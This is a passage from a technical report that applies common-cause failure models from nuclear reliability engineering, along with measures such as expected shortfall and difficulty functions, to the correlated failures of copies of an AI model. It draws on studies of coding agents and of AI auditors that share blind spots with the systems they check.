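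If a method always chooses one of the models' answers, whether by a vote or by sending each question to the model that seems best suited, its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − W. On MATH-500, the best single model answered 83.6% of the questions correctly, and perfect selection among all 67 models would have reached 94.8%. Real methods may fall far short of this limit. In a separate test with 15 models, four programs that chose a model for each question were barely more accurate than always using the best one.

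W is too strict a measure of systemic harm because it does not count a day on which 1,999 of the insurers' 2,000 agents fail. Adding instances can also lower W but cannot raise it, so an assessor should not use it to compare populations of different sizes.

### The failing share and expected shortfall

The failing share, which is the number of failures in a round divided by the number of instances, avoids both problems. The assessor calculates it for each round and records how often it exceeds each level. W is the chance that the share is 100%. The average share is the ordinary failure rate, and when all instances fail equally often, the variance of the share gives the average correlation. The full distribution contains more information than W, the failure rate, or the average correlation.

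Two hypothetical versions of the insurers' population show how much more. In both, members fail only on the bad days listed, and those who fail on a partly bad day are selected at random.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad days | Half the agents fail on 4% of days | All fail on 0.75% of days; a fifth fail on another 6.25% |
| Average failing share | 2% | 2% |
| Correlation ρ | 0.49 | 0.49 |
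| n_eff | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Days a year above the 65% mark | 0 | About 3 |

An assessor with only the failure rate, the correlation and n_eff could not tell A from B, even though B causes systemic harm about three times a year and A never does. The distribution still doesn't show which instances fail. If the same small insurer's agents were among those that failed on every bad day, its customers would be harmed far more than average.

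A regulator often wants one number that also reflects how bad the worst days are. Expected shortfall is the mean loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1% of days. For a loss Y and a level τ, such as 99%, the formula is

ES_τ(Y) = 1/(1 − τ) × ∫ VaR_u(Y) du, with u running from τ to 1,

where VaR_u is the loss that Y stays at or below with probability u. If the loss is the failing share, the expected shortfall for the worst 1% of days is 50% in population A and 80% in population B.

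Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, used expected shortfall to prove that a larger population does not dilute a common shock. The two authors work in the US Federal Reserve System and describe the paper as preliminary and their own view. In their model, a shock with probability p does harm M to every agent, and each agent also suffers independent background harm with mean μ. As the number of agents grows, the background harm averages out to μ, but the shock affects all of them or none. Average harm is therefore close to M + μ when the shock occurs and to μ when it does not. If the shock is rarer than the tail (p is at most 1 − τ), all the shock rounds fall among the worst cases, and the expected shortfall approaches

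Mp / (1 − τ) + μ.

The ordinary mean is only Mp + μ. Take the earlier example of a total shock with a probability of 0.1% and a background failure rate of 1%. For the worst 1% of rounds, the formula gives 0.001/0.01 + 0.01 = 11%, against a mean of 1.1%. (The formula adds background failures even when everyone has already failed. Without this double count the figure is 10.9%.)

Without the shock, expected shortfall would be about 1.9% for 1,000 instances and about 1.1% for 100,000. With the shock, it falls from nearly 12% to 11% and then hardly changes. The 99th percentile would not reflect the shock, which occurs in fewer than one round in a hundred, so in a large population the failing share at that percentile is about 1%.

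In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, the shock has a probability of 3%, and the expected shortfall over the worst 5% of cases is 0.75 in units of the shock's harm, against a mean of 0.18. Their simulation with 2,048 agents gave an expected shortfall of 0.752. All their figures are illustrative, and they call estimating real values the central open problem. The theorem shows how a common shock affects a population, but not how often such shocks happen.

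Expected shortfall also depends on where the tail begins. Suppose 60% of instances use one model and 40% use an unrelated one, and each model has a 0.1% chance of its own total shock in each round. Expected shortfall for the worst 1% of rounds is still about 11%, as with a single model, because the shocks are smaller but twice as frequent. Yet the split reduces the chance that more than 65% of instances fail from one in a thousand to about one in a million. For the worst 0.1% of rounds, the split does reduce expected shortfall, from 100% to about 61%. If a shock is more common than the tail, expected shortfall doesn't reflect how often it occurs. For example, shocks with probabilities of 2% and 5% both give 100% for the worst 1% of rounds.

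Expected shortfall reflects contagion as well as shared causes. Nagaraj and Lee extend their model so that each agent adds a fraction λ of its peers' average harm to its own, which multiplies the limit by 1/(1 − λ), doubling it at λ = 0.5. They also show that agents with no shared component can have a tail that does not shrink as the number of agents grows, if they imitate one another more when conditions are bad. No experiment has yet tested the conjecture that agents do this. An assessor who sees a high expected shortfall still has to find out, for instance by isolating the instances, whether they failed from one cause or passed the failure to one another.

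### Matching the metric to the decision

| Decision | Metric | Example among the insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Is a second model a useful backup for the first? | Joint failure rate of the pair, with ρ | Model B rechecks claims that Model A rejects |
| Might two models have a common origin? | Agreement on wrong answers, or Goel and colleagues' measure | The regulator suspects that Model B learned from Model A |
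| How much evidence is agreement among several instances? | n_eff | Five agents all recommend rejecting a claim |
| Could choosing among the available models' answers prevent a failure? | W | An insurer sends each claim to whichever model seems best suited |
| Will failures exceed what the system can absorb? | Chance that the failing share passes a set mark | More than 1,300 agents fail in one day |
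| How much spare capacity is needed for bad days? | Expected shortfall | Number of contract adjusters to keep on call |

Researchers who audit several deployed systems that judge the same people use two further measures, the systemic failure rate and the homogenization ratio.

The regulator should start with the chance of passing the 65% mark, because the reserve staff can cope only below it. Expected shortfall is a useful second figure if harm keeps growing after that point, provided the regulator fixes the tail in advance and tries at least one narrower tail. Both require records of many instances in the same rounds, and a year of daily records would probably miss a shock that comes once in a thousand days. Pairwise figures are much easier to collect and are good enough to decide which models to test together first, but the regulator should still run the joint test even if the correlation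 is low.

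## Common-cause failure models from reliability engineering

Since the 1970s, reliability engineers have explicitly modeled how groups of pumps, valves and diesel generators fail together. Beta-factor, multiple Greek letter and alpha-factor models divide a component's failure probability between failures it suffers alone and failures it shares with others. Shock models describe the events that strike a group and how many components each event disables.

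Suppose a plant has four identical pumps, any one of which can do the job. Staff test all four together 2,900 times and record 100 failure events.

| Pumps failing in one event | Events | Component failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 116 |

The average pump failed 29 times in 2,900 tests, so its total failure probability, Q_t, is 1%. If the pumps failed independently, all four would fail together in one test in 100 million (0.01⁴), but they did so in two of the 2,900 tests.

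The models exist because plants rarely have records this good. With such records, an analyst could simply divide 2 by 2,900. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) describes the usual situation, in which the analyst has a large set of data on how often single components fail and a much smaller set, often from elsewhere, on joint failures. A model lets the analyst estimate Q_t from the first set and the proportions of joint failures from the second.

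The first three families all start from a quantity Q_k, the probability that one particular set of k components, and no others, fails from one cause. They assume that Q_k is the same for every set of that size. Pump A can fail alone, with any one of three partners, with any of three pairs, or with all three others, so

Q_t = Q₁ + 3Q₂ + 3Q₃ + Q₄.

For a group of m components, the coefficient of Q_k is C(m − 1, k − 1), the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 components that fail.

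### The beta-factor model

The beta-factor model has one parameter besides Q_t. A share β of each component's failures come from a common cause, and every common cause disables the whole group:

Q₁ = (1 − β)Q_t, Q_m = βQ_t, and nothing in between.

In the example, 26 of the 116 component failures were shared, so β = 26/116 = 0.224. Under the model, the probability that all four pumps fail is then 0.224 × 1%, or 0.22%.

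That is more than three times the recorded frequency. The model treats the 26 shared component failures as if they had come in fours, which would make 6.5 failures of all four pumps, but the records contain only two. Engineers often accept this error because it seems cautious, and it is if the plant can manage with one or two working pumps. If the plant needs three of the four, however, any two failures would stop it, and the model underestimates that risk. It predicts that two or more pumps will fail in 0.22% of tests, while the records contain ten such events (0.34%).

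The model is attractive because the analyst needs to know only whether each component failure was shared, not how many other components shared it. In a group of two, this simplification loses no information, because a shared failure always involves both components.

### Greek letters and alpha factors

The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for each further component that can fail. For four components:

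- β is the probability that a component's failure is shared with at least one other.
- γ is the probability that a failure shared with at least one other is shared with at least two.
- δ is the probability that a failure shared with at least two others is shared with all three.

The joint probabilities follow by multiplication:

Q₁ = (1 − β)Q_t
Q₂ = β(1 − γ)Q_t / 3
Q₃ = βγ(1 − δ)Q_t / 3
Q₄ = βγδQ_t

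The counts give β = 26/116, γ = 14/26 and δ = 8/14. Their product is 8/116, so Q₄ is 0.069%. Setting γ and δ to 1 reduces the model to the beta-factor model.

The alpha-factor model counts events instead of component failures. Each alpha factor, α_k, is the fraction of failure events in which exactly k components fail. In the example, α₁ is 0.90, α₂ is 0.06, and α₃ and α₄ are both 0.02. If staff test the whole group together, the formula is

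Q_k = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (α_k / α_t) × Q_t, where α_t = α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mα_m.

The term α_t is the average number of components that fail per event, here 1.16. For all four pumps,

Q₄ = 4 × (0.02 / 1.16) × 1% = 0.069%.

The two models agree on Q₂ and Q₃ as well, since they describe the same data in different terms, but they differ in how their parameters are estimated. An event that disables four pumps adds four entries to the Greek-letter counts but only one to the alpha-factor counts. An analyst who treats the four entries as separate observations will be too confident in the result. Krcal and Bäckström (2014), in *Time Dependent Analysis with Common Cause Failure Events in RiskSpectrum*, prefer alpha factors partly because analysts can estimate them directly from test data. Both models need a record of how many components failed in each event, and both need more parameters as the group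 grows.

### How the test schedule changes the answer

The calculation above assumes non-staggered testing, in which staff test the whole group in one session. Many plants instead test one pump at a time, with a wait between tests, so that some pumps always remain available. Staff test the rest of the group immediately only if the scheduled pump fails.

Suppose the same 100 events had come from a staggered schedule. A scheduled test finds a failed pump 1% of the time, so 100 events imply 10,000 scheduled tests. A failure of all four pumps would have shown up in any one of those tests, whichever pump was due, and it did so twice. The probability is therefore 2 in 10,000, or 0.020%, less than a third of the earlier figure. The matching formula is

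Q_k = α_k Q_t / C(m − 1, k − 1).

Analysts still disagree about which formula to apply. In *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, Degonish (2026), who works for the plant operator Vistra, points out that industry data seldom record how staff tested the components, and that the prior distributions combined with those data mix staggered and non-staggered testing. The choice is fairly clear for emergency diesel generators, because safety rules require staff to check the second generator within 24 hours of finding the first inoperable, but it may not be clear for other equipment. Degonish compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle exceeds a certain length depends on how one draws the chord.

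Krcal and Bäckström warn against a related mistake, counting the same tests twice. Some software tracks each component over time and, whenever a component passes a test, sets the probability of every joint failure involving it to zero. An analyst who also uses the staggered formula in such software credits those tests again, which lowers the calculated risk without justification.

### Shock models

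The binomial failure rate model is the best-known shock model. Shocks hit the group with probability μ per test, and each component then fails with probability p, independently of the others. A second kind of shock, called lethal, occurs with probability ω and disables everything. Components also fail alone, for their own reasons, with probability Q_I. For a group of m:

Q₁ = Q_I + μp(1 − p)^(m−1)
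Q_k = μp^k(1 − p)^(m−k), for k from 2 to m − 1
Q_m = μp^m + ω

Without lethal shocks, the model best fits the ten shared events in the example at p = 0.53. It then predicts about 5.1 double, 3.8 triple and 1.1 quadruple failures, compared with 6, 2 and 2 in the records. The predicted probability of all four pumps failing is 0.037%, about half the observed frequency.

Adding lethal shocks lets the model match the counts exactly. When p is 1/3, ordinary shocks cause three double failures for every triple. About 20 ordinary shocks in the 2,900 tests then account for all the double and triple failures but only 0.25 quadruple failures, so lethal shocks must account for the other 1.75. The probability that all four fail is again 0.069%.

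The lethal term is needed to fit some published alpha factors. Krcal and Bäckström reproduce five sets for groups of four, and in two of them, failures of all four are more common than failures of three but less common than failures of two. No single value of p can produce that pattern alone.

| Model | Parameters for a group of four | All four fail | Two or more fail from one cause |
|---|---|---|---|
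| Beta-factor | Q_t, β | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| Multiple Greek letter | Q_t, β, γ, δ | 0.069% | 0.34% |
| Alpha-factor, tested together | Q_t and four alpha factors that sum to 1 | 0.069% | 0.34% |
| Binomial failure rate, no lethal shocks | Q_I, μ, p | 0.037% | 0.34% |
| Binomial failure rate, with lethal shocks | Q_I, μ, p, ω | 0.069% | 0.34% |

A shock model keeps the same three or four parameters however large the group is, so it can be used to predict the behaviour of a group of 40 from records of groups of four. This assumes that p stays the same and that components respond independently to an ordinary shock. Shocks are also hard to count. In the fit with lethal shocks, about four of the 20 ordinary shocks disabled nothing and left no record, and another eight disabled one pump each and looked like ordinary single failures.

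### A checklist for β

Designers often need a value of β before a system has failed. Part 6 of IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a checklist for estimating β, in which designers collect points for each measure they have in place against common-cause failure. The measures cover physical separation, diversity of technology, complexity and experience with the design, analysis of past failures, procedures, training, control of the environment and environmental testing. For example, designers earn points for running the cables of two channels along separate routes and for building the channels on different principles. Frequent automatic self-tests raise the score further, because they may catch the first failure before the second occurs.

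| Score | β for logic units | β for sensors and valves |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to just under 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to just under 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |

These values apply to a pair of components. The 2010 edition adjusts them for larger groups. For a group of four, it multiplies β by 0.3 if the group fails only when all four components fail, and by 1.75 if the group fails as soon as two do. The second correction addresses the weakness of the plain beta-factor model described above. In the pump example, a pump shares about 14% of its failures with one particular partner, which is more than the checklist's maximum.

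The checklist's points come from engineering judgement rather than failure records. One extra point at the boundary of 70 cuts a sensor's β from 5% to 2%, which lowers the calculated probability of joint failure. The checklist is most useful as a record of which defences a designer considered. Its output is a reasonable starting value that an analyst should replace when failure data become available.

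### Prior distributions and Bayesian updating

Nuclear analysts have some data on joint failures, but for any one type of equipment they may have only a handful of events. They therefore start from a prior distribution, which expresses what they expect the alpha factors to be, and update it with the events they observe. The usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to sets of fractions that add up to 1. It has an expected value t_k for each alpha factor and a weight s, which acts like a number of imaginary events. After N real events, of which n_k disabled k components, the expected value becomes

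(n_k + s·t_k) / (N + s).

Troffaes and colleagues show how much the prior can matter. In their example, a group of four components has had 36 failure events, of which 35 disabled one component and one disabled two. None disabled all four, so the raw estimate of α₄, the fraction of events that do, is zero. That estimate is implausible. A prior that expects 0.5% of events to disable all four, and has a weight of ten events, gives an α₄ of about 0.1%. A uniform prior, which amounts to adding one imaginary event of each size, gives 2.5%. If each component fails 1% of the time and staff test the group together, the probability that all four fail is 0.004% with the first prior and 0.085% with the second, a 20-fold difference from the same data.

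In the pump example, which has two observed quadruple failures, the same two priors give 0.065% and 0.095%. A couple of observed total failures therefore constrain the estimate more than any refinement of the prior.

As a remedy, Troffaes and colleagues propose updating a whole set of priors at once and reporting the highest and lowest results. They consider prior weights between 1 and 10 reasonable for this kind of problem. An analyst who assumes no prior knowledge of the 36-event group would report α₄ as between 0 and 2.7% with a weight of 1, or between 0 and 22% with a weight of 10. Ranges this wide are awkward for decision-makers, but they fairly reflect what 36 events with no triple or quadruple failures can establish.

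US nuclear practice relies on generic priors, which pool failures across many plants and kinds of equipment. The 1998 guideline NUREG/CR-5485 lists several ways to build them. The method that analysts adopted starts by converting every recorded event to a common group size. For example, if two of three pumps failed, a random pair from that group would contain both failed pumps with probability 1/3 and only one of them with probability 2/3. Converting to a larger group is harder, because the analyst has to guess whether pumps that did not exist would have failed too. After the conversion, the analyst calculates the average alpha factors and fits a deliberately broad distribution around them.

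Ma, Atwood and Schroeder (2021) had to reconstruct parts of this process in *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors*, because the details behind the guideline were never published and the best account was a white paper from 2010. Two analysts check the coding of each event, and further reviewers check the results, but Ma and colleagues acknowledge that classification still depends on engineering judgement.

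The current generic prior for a group of two draws on events from 1997 to 2015. It is a beta distribution (the two-outcome case of the Dirichlet) with parameters 0.469 and 22.4, which amounts to about 23 imaginary events, of which just under half an event is a joint failure. Its mean for α₂ is 2.05%. Degonish applies it to diesel generators that failed to start. The records contain about 145 single failures and one joint failure, so the raw estimate is 1/146.4, or 0.68%. The update gives

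(0.469 + 1) / (22.9 + 146.4) = 0.87%.

Here the data outweigh the prior by more than six to one. With ten recorded failures instead of 146, the prior would dominate.

### Fewer events and better-matched priors

The proportion of failures that are shared differs between kinds of equipment, although pooling assumes it is similar. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and all other equipment. Compared with the generic priors, the average alpha factors for joint failure are 40% to 70% lower for pumps and generators, 20% to 100% higher for valves, and two to three times as high for strainers, which filter debris out of cooling water. The gaps mostly narrow once the priors are updated with data. The researchers, who include NRC and Idaho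 National Laboratory staff, plan to replace the generic priors with the specific ones in the next regular update.

All of these estimates are getting harder to make because safety performance has improved. In the US data, common-cause events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, and events that disabled a complete group fell from 5 a year to one every two years. Analysts have repeatedly dropped older records to keep the estimates current, and they now use a moving 15-year window. Each time the window moves, it loses more common-cause events than it gains. Ma and colleagues conclude that the field may need a new method.

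The pump example has the same weakness despite its 100 events, because only two of them disabled all four pumps. The 95% interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.008% to 0.25%. The beta-factor model's estimate of 0.22%, which looked far too high, is within that range.

### Symmetry within groups

All the models above treat the components in a group as interchangeable. Suppose pumps A and B stand in a damp room and account for all six double failures. The alpha-factor model would spread these failures evenly over the six possible pairs, giving each a probability of 0.034%. The true figure would be 0.21% for A and B and zero for every other pair. The average is correct, but a manager who took C and D out of service for maintenance would be relying on A and B, the only pair prone to failing together.

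Analysts can drop the assumption, but Troffaes and colleagues note that the formulas become much more complicated. Analysts also need more data, because they must estimate a separate probability for each subset of components. Data are also a problem when analysts extend a group across two reactors at one site. The existing alpha factors come from failures within single reactors, and Ma and colleagues report a concern that they overstate how often equipment in different reactors fails together. Idaho National Laboratory plans a limited study of diesel generators, water pumps and strainers to check whether they do.

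### Causes lumped together

An alpha factor averages over every cause in the records. This is acceptable for a long-run estimate but less suitable for assessing an actual failure. If a pump fails because a mechanic skipped a step, the chance that the other pumps share the fault depends on how maintenance errors spread, and records of floods and manufacturing defects are mostly irrelevant. Plant operators have criticized the NRC's assessments of individual events, which grade how serious a plant's lapse was, for this reason.

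The causal alpha-factor model uses a separate set of alpha factors for each of five groups of causes: component, design, environment, human and other. In each set, αₖ is the fraction of events from that cause that disabled k components. Averaging the sets, weighted by how common each cause is, gives the ordinary alpha factors, so the two models are consistent. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the ordinary α₂ is 1.07%, compared with 1.52% for design causes, 1.94% for human causes and 3.47% for environmental causes. An assessor who knows the cause of a failure may therefore estimate α₂ at about three times the average.

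Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, argue that the records cannot support this much detail. They work for EPRI and for Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, so they write from the industry's side, but their main objections are about the data, and anyone with access to it can check them. The database allows one cause per event, while real failures usually have several. In one textbook case, humidity from a steam leak caused a pump to fail, but only because maintenance staff had not sealed the control cabinet. The event could reasonably count as environmental or human.

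Coding is also inconsistent. Wishart and colleagues found a joint failure of three components recorded as a manufacturing error, although the separate record for one of the components gave wear as the cause. Of the failures with an unknown cause, about 438 were independent and only two were common-cause events. Analysts may investigate joint failures more thoroughly and so seldom leave their cause blank; unknown causes are probably no less likely to affect several components.

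Splitting the data five ways also leaves very little data in each part. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, meaning the upper end of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle value. For 5% of them, the error factor is above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would discard every estimate with an error factor above 20 and ask experts for a judgement. Ma and colleagues do not propose this, but they too prefer the component-specific estimates to the causal ones for now.

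The most useful proposal from Wishart and colleagues concerns extreme environmental stress, such as debris that blocks a plant's water intake. For these causes α₂ is 0.219, about ten times the general average. They want to remove such events from the alpha factors and model them explicitly as consequences of the storm or blockage that triggered them. The analyst would estimate how often the intake becomes blocked and how many pumps fail when it does. This takes more work for each hazard, but it avoids overestimating the risk of common-cause failure in ordinary conditions and underestimating it during an extreme event.

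## Adapting the failure models to AI instances

An AI instance fails when it receives an input that its model handles badly. A pump can fail at a task it managed yesterday because a bearing has worn out, but a model's weights don't wear out, so the same input will probably cause trouble next month too. Chance mostly determines which inputs arrive. An instance's failure rate is therefore an average over inputs, and it changes when the mix of inputs changes, even if the model doesn't.

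Copies of a model share every weight. If they generated text without randomness and received identical inputs, they would all fail or all succeed, and β would be 1. With some randomness, one copy may get an input right that another gets wrong. The failure model has to cover the range between β = 1 and full independence.

A provider may replace a model within months, and the new version may fail on different inputs. Nuclear analysts can pool 15 years of records because a pump installed in 2015 still resembles one installed today. An assessor of AI models can use records from earlier versions as a prior, but should give them little weight.

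### The difficulty function

Software engineers studied input-dependent failures long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and a majority vote decides the output. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modelled this with a difficulty function, θ(x), the probability that a program fails on input x. The randomness in their model comes from how each team writes its program. For copies of one AI model, it comes from sampling each copy's output, and θ(x) is the probability that an instance fails on input x.

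Suppose n instances receive the same input and do not communicate. Once the input is fixed, only each instance's own random choices remain, so the instances fail independently of one another and all n fail with probability θ(x)ⁿ. Averaging over the inputs X that the population receives gives the all-fail rate:

W = E[θ(X)ⁿ].

For two instances with an average failure rate of p, this becomes

E[θ(X)²] = p² + Var(θ).

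Independent instances would fail together with probability p², so any excess over p² comes from some inputs being harder than others. The pairwise correlation ρ is Var(θ) / (p(1 − p)). Since a variance can't be negative, copies that receive the same inputs fail together at least as often as independent instances would.

As the population grows, the failing share on input x approaches θ(x). The distribution of θ across inputs is then the distribution of the failing share. Three cases with the same 1% average failure rate show how much it can vary:

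| Difficulty | ρ | Failing share among 1,000 instances | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ is 1% on every input | 0 | About 1% on every input | Almost zero |
| θ is 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest | 1 | 100% on 1% of inputs | 1% |
| θ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs and 0 on the rest | 0.49 | About 50% on 2% of inputs | Almost zero |

When θ is 0.5 on 2% of inputs, half the population fails on those inputs, but W is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. An assessor who reported only W would conclude that this population was as safe as one with evenly spread errors. The population causes systemic harm on 2% of inputs if harm begins when 30% of instances fail, but practically never if it begins at 65%.

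Voting among the copies would not help in this case. With many copies, a majority vote makes errors less likely when θ(x) is below 0.5 and more likely when it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the vote is as likely to be wrong as right, so the group is wrong on 1% of inputs, the same rate as a single instance.

The shock models for pumps are special cases of the model based on the difficulty function θ. Lethal shocks correspond to inputs on which θ is 1, and ordinary shocks to inputs on which θ has one fixed, raised value. A difficulty function can take any number of values, which suits language models better because their mistakes range from occasional slips to errors they make every time.

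The formula for W assumes that every instance receives the same input. The insurers' agents read different claims, so on any day the failing share depends on the average of θ over that day's claims. If Model A handles burst-pipe claims badly, a hard frost would raise the error rate of all 1,200 agents that use it, even though no two read the same claim. The formula also assumes that the input is the only varying thing the instances share. An assessor can allow for a shared filter or data feed by treating its current state as part of the input.

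### Estimating θ by repeated sampling

To estimate θ(x) for a model, an evaluator can run m fresh instances on one input, using the deployed prompt, tools and randomness settings, and count the number k that fail. The estimate is k/m. Estimating θ(x) for human programmers would require commissioning many more programs.

Suppose an evaluator tries 10,000 inputs five times each. All three cases in the table above would produce about 500 failures in 50,000 runs, but in very different patterns.

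| Failures in five runs | θ = 1% everywhere | θ = 1 on 1% of inputs | θ = 0.5 on 2% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 480 inputs | 0 | 31 |
| Two | 10 | 0 | 63 |
| Three | 0 | 0 | 63 |
| Four | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Five | 0 | 100 | 6 |

A single run per input, as before, could not tell the cases apart.

Small numbers of runs exaggerate the variation in difficulty. In the last column, six inputs fail all five runs and seem certain to fail, although their θ is only 0.5. Another six or so never fail and look safe. Averaging k(k − 1) / (m(m − 1)) over all inputs corrects for this and gives an unbiased estimate of E[θ²], the rate at which two instances fail together. For the last column, the estimate is 0.50%, which is correct. Similar formulas work for groups of up to m instances. Estimating W for a larger group requires more runs or an assumption about the shape of θ's distribution.

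Chen asked one model the same questions repeatedly and found a correlation of 0.80, which suggests that θ is often close to 0 or 1. The correlation would be 1 if, for each question, the model were either always right or always wrong.

When the provider releases a new version, the evaluator should repeat the runs on the same stored inputs and compare θ input by input. Even if the average failure rate has not changed, the new version may now fail on the inputs that matter most.

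### Different designs

Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the theory to teams that deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and two programs written by methods A and B fail together with probability

E[θ_A(X) θ_B(X)] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Two different models can therefore fail together less often than independent models would, for example if Model A misreads burst-pipe claims and Model B misreads theft claims. Whether real designs ever achieve this has to be tested. The same formula applies during a gradual update, when some instances run the old version and others run the new one.

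### Evidence from programs written to one specification

Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification, without consulting one another. The program uses 15 largely geometric conditions to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recounts that the programs failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

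Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment in June 2026 with AI coding agents instead of students. They used 23 models in five agent products and asked each model to write the program once in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language or the agent did not remove the correlation, and many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

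Most of these joint failures came from one mistake. Two of the conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that encloses them. The published totals fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs, θ would be about 0.38 across all the agents and languages. This resembles the case in which half the population fails, and an assessor who looked only at W would miss it.

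Ron and colleagues also had every possible group of three programs vote. The average fell from 387 failures per million inputs for single programs to 131 for groups of three, which they call strong evidence in favour of N-version programming. But the average for single programs includes one program that failed 10,469 times, and almost any two partners would outvote it. On the 419 shared inputs, the same totals imply that voting reduced the average only from about 157 failures to 131. None of the 11 programs from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, failed, so choosing one of them would have worked better than voting.

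Each agent wrote one program per model and language, so the experiment can't show how much copies of the same agent differ. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) provides better evidence. The researchers gave 12 models 224 programming-contest problems. Each model produced five programs for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on ten ordinary tests and about 20 difficult ones per problem.

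On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance, and on difficult tests 72% did. Programs from the same model shared more failures than programs from different models. Prompt style made almost no difference, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution.

Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much of the benefit of independent voting remained. On average, 88% of single programs were fully correct, compared with 90% of groups of three and 91% of groups of five.

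| | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain expected under independence, all groups | 43% | 44% |
| Same, when all the programs come from one model | 27% | 24% |

Copies of one model therefore gain only about a quarter as much from voting as independent programs would. Mixing models helped, but the best mixture did not beat the best single model. Groups drawn from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS were right 97% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone.

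The researchers also examined roughly 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the grid's contents were arranged. An assessor who compared only which tests each program failed would have overestimated the number of separate causes.

The independence baseline treats all the tests of one kind for a problem as equally hard, so part of the shortfall comes from tests that would be hard for any programmer. This makes no difference to an operator, since the programs fail together either way, but the results do not show how much of the correlation would disappear if the models had nothing in common. The study also left out the largest models and used contest problems, which are short and precisely specified. Nogueira and colleagues argue that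 larger projects with vaguer requirements would produce more joint failures. This is plausible, but the study did not test it.

### Identical software in nuclear plants

Safety software in nuclear plants fails too rarely for analysts to estimate θ by testing, so Shorthill and colleagues instead derive β from a checklist. They widened the range of β to 0.001–0.999 because identical programs could share nearly all their failures. The checklist gives the most weight to diversity and input similarity.

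The checklist was applied to a system that shuts down a reactor. Eight processors, all running the same software, compare sensor readings with safety limits. They are arranged in four pairs, each with its own sensors. The checklist gave a β of 0.429 for software faults that disable all eight processors and 0.568 for faults that disable one pair. Together, these account for 99.7% of each processor's software failures. The corresponding hardware figures are 0.045 and 0.123.

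The method gives an oddly low β of 0.568 to the processors in the next stage, which vote on the signals from the first eight, and treats the remaining 43% of their failures as independent. These processors all have the same software and inputs, so without any randomness they should all fail together, with a β close to 1. Their β is low because the method adds up one β for each group that a processor belongs to, and they belong to only one group. If an assessor used the method for AI instances, the copies with the most in common could likewise appear the most independent.

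*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same figures in a risk assessment for a whole plant. The shutdown system fails about 1.3 times in a million demands, and over 95% of that risk comes from a mechanical fault that stops the control rods from dropping. Software faults contribute very little, even though the processors share nearly all of them. One reason is that the estimated software failure rate is only about 0.02% per processor, a figure based on a model of human error during development, not on tests. The plant also has other ways to trigger a shutdown, including manual controls. The result therefore gives little reassurance about AI instances that fail 1% of the time and have no separate backup.

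Some analysts avoid estimating β. Bao and colleagues describe a 2021 proposal from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body, to assume that a software fault disables the entire system and then calculate how much the risk to the plant increases. They object that this makes digital equipment look less safe than it is. The calculation is still a sensible first step for AI, where measured values of β are lacking. The insurers' regulator should therefore investigate the shared filter, which could disable all 2,000 agents, before trying to estimate a precise β for Model A.

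### From shared components to a beta factor

To get from an inventory of shared components to a beta factor, an assessor has to know how strongly each component ties failures together. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose a way to do this. They ask how often an AI auditor would miss the same fault as the AI system it is checking. In their model, each shared component c, such as the model family or a safety filter, makes both systems miss a fault with probability π_c, independently of the other components. The probability that at least one component does so is

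π = 1 − ∏(1 − π_c).

On all other faults, each system misses independently with probability a. The total miss rate p, the beta factor and the correlation are then

p = π + (1 − π)a
β = π / p
ρ = β(1 − a).

This is the common-shock model introduced earlier, in which adding members cannot reduce the all-fail rate below π. Here π combines the contributions of individual components. For example, if a shared model has a π_c of 1% and a shared filter has a π_c of 0.5%, π is about 1.5%, and replacing the filter reduces it to 1%.

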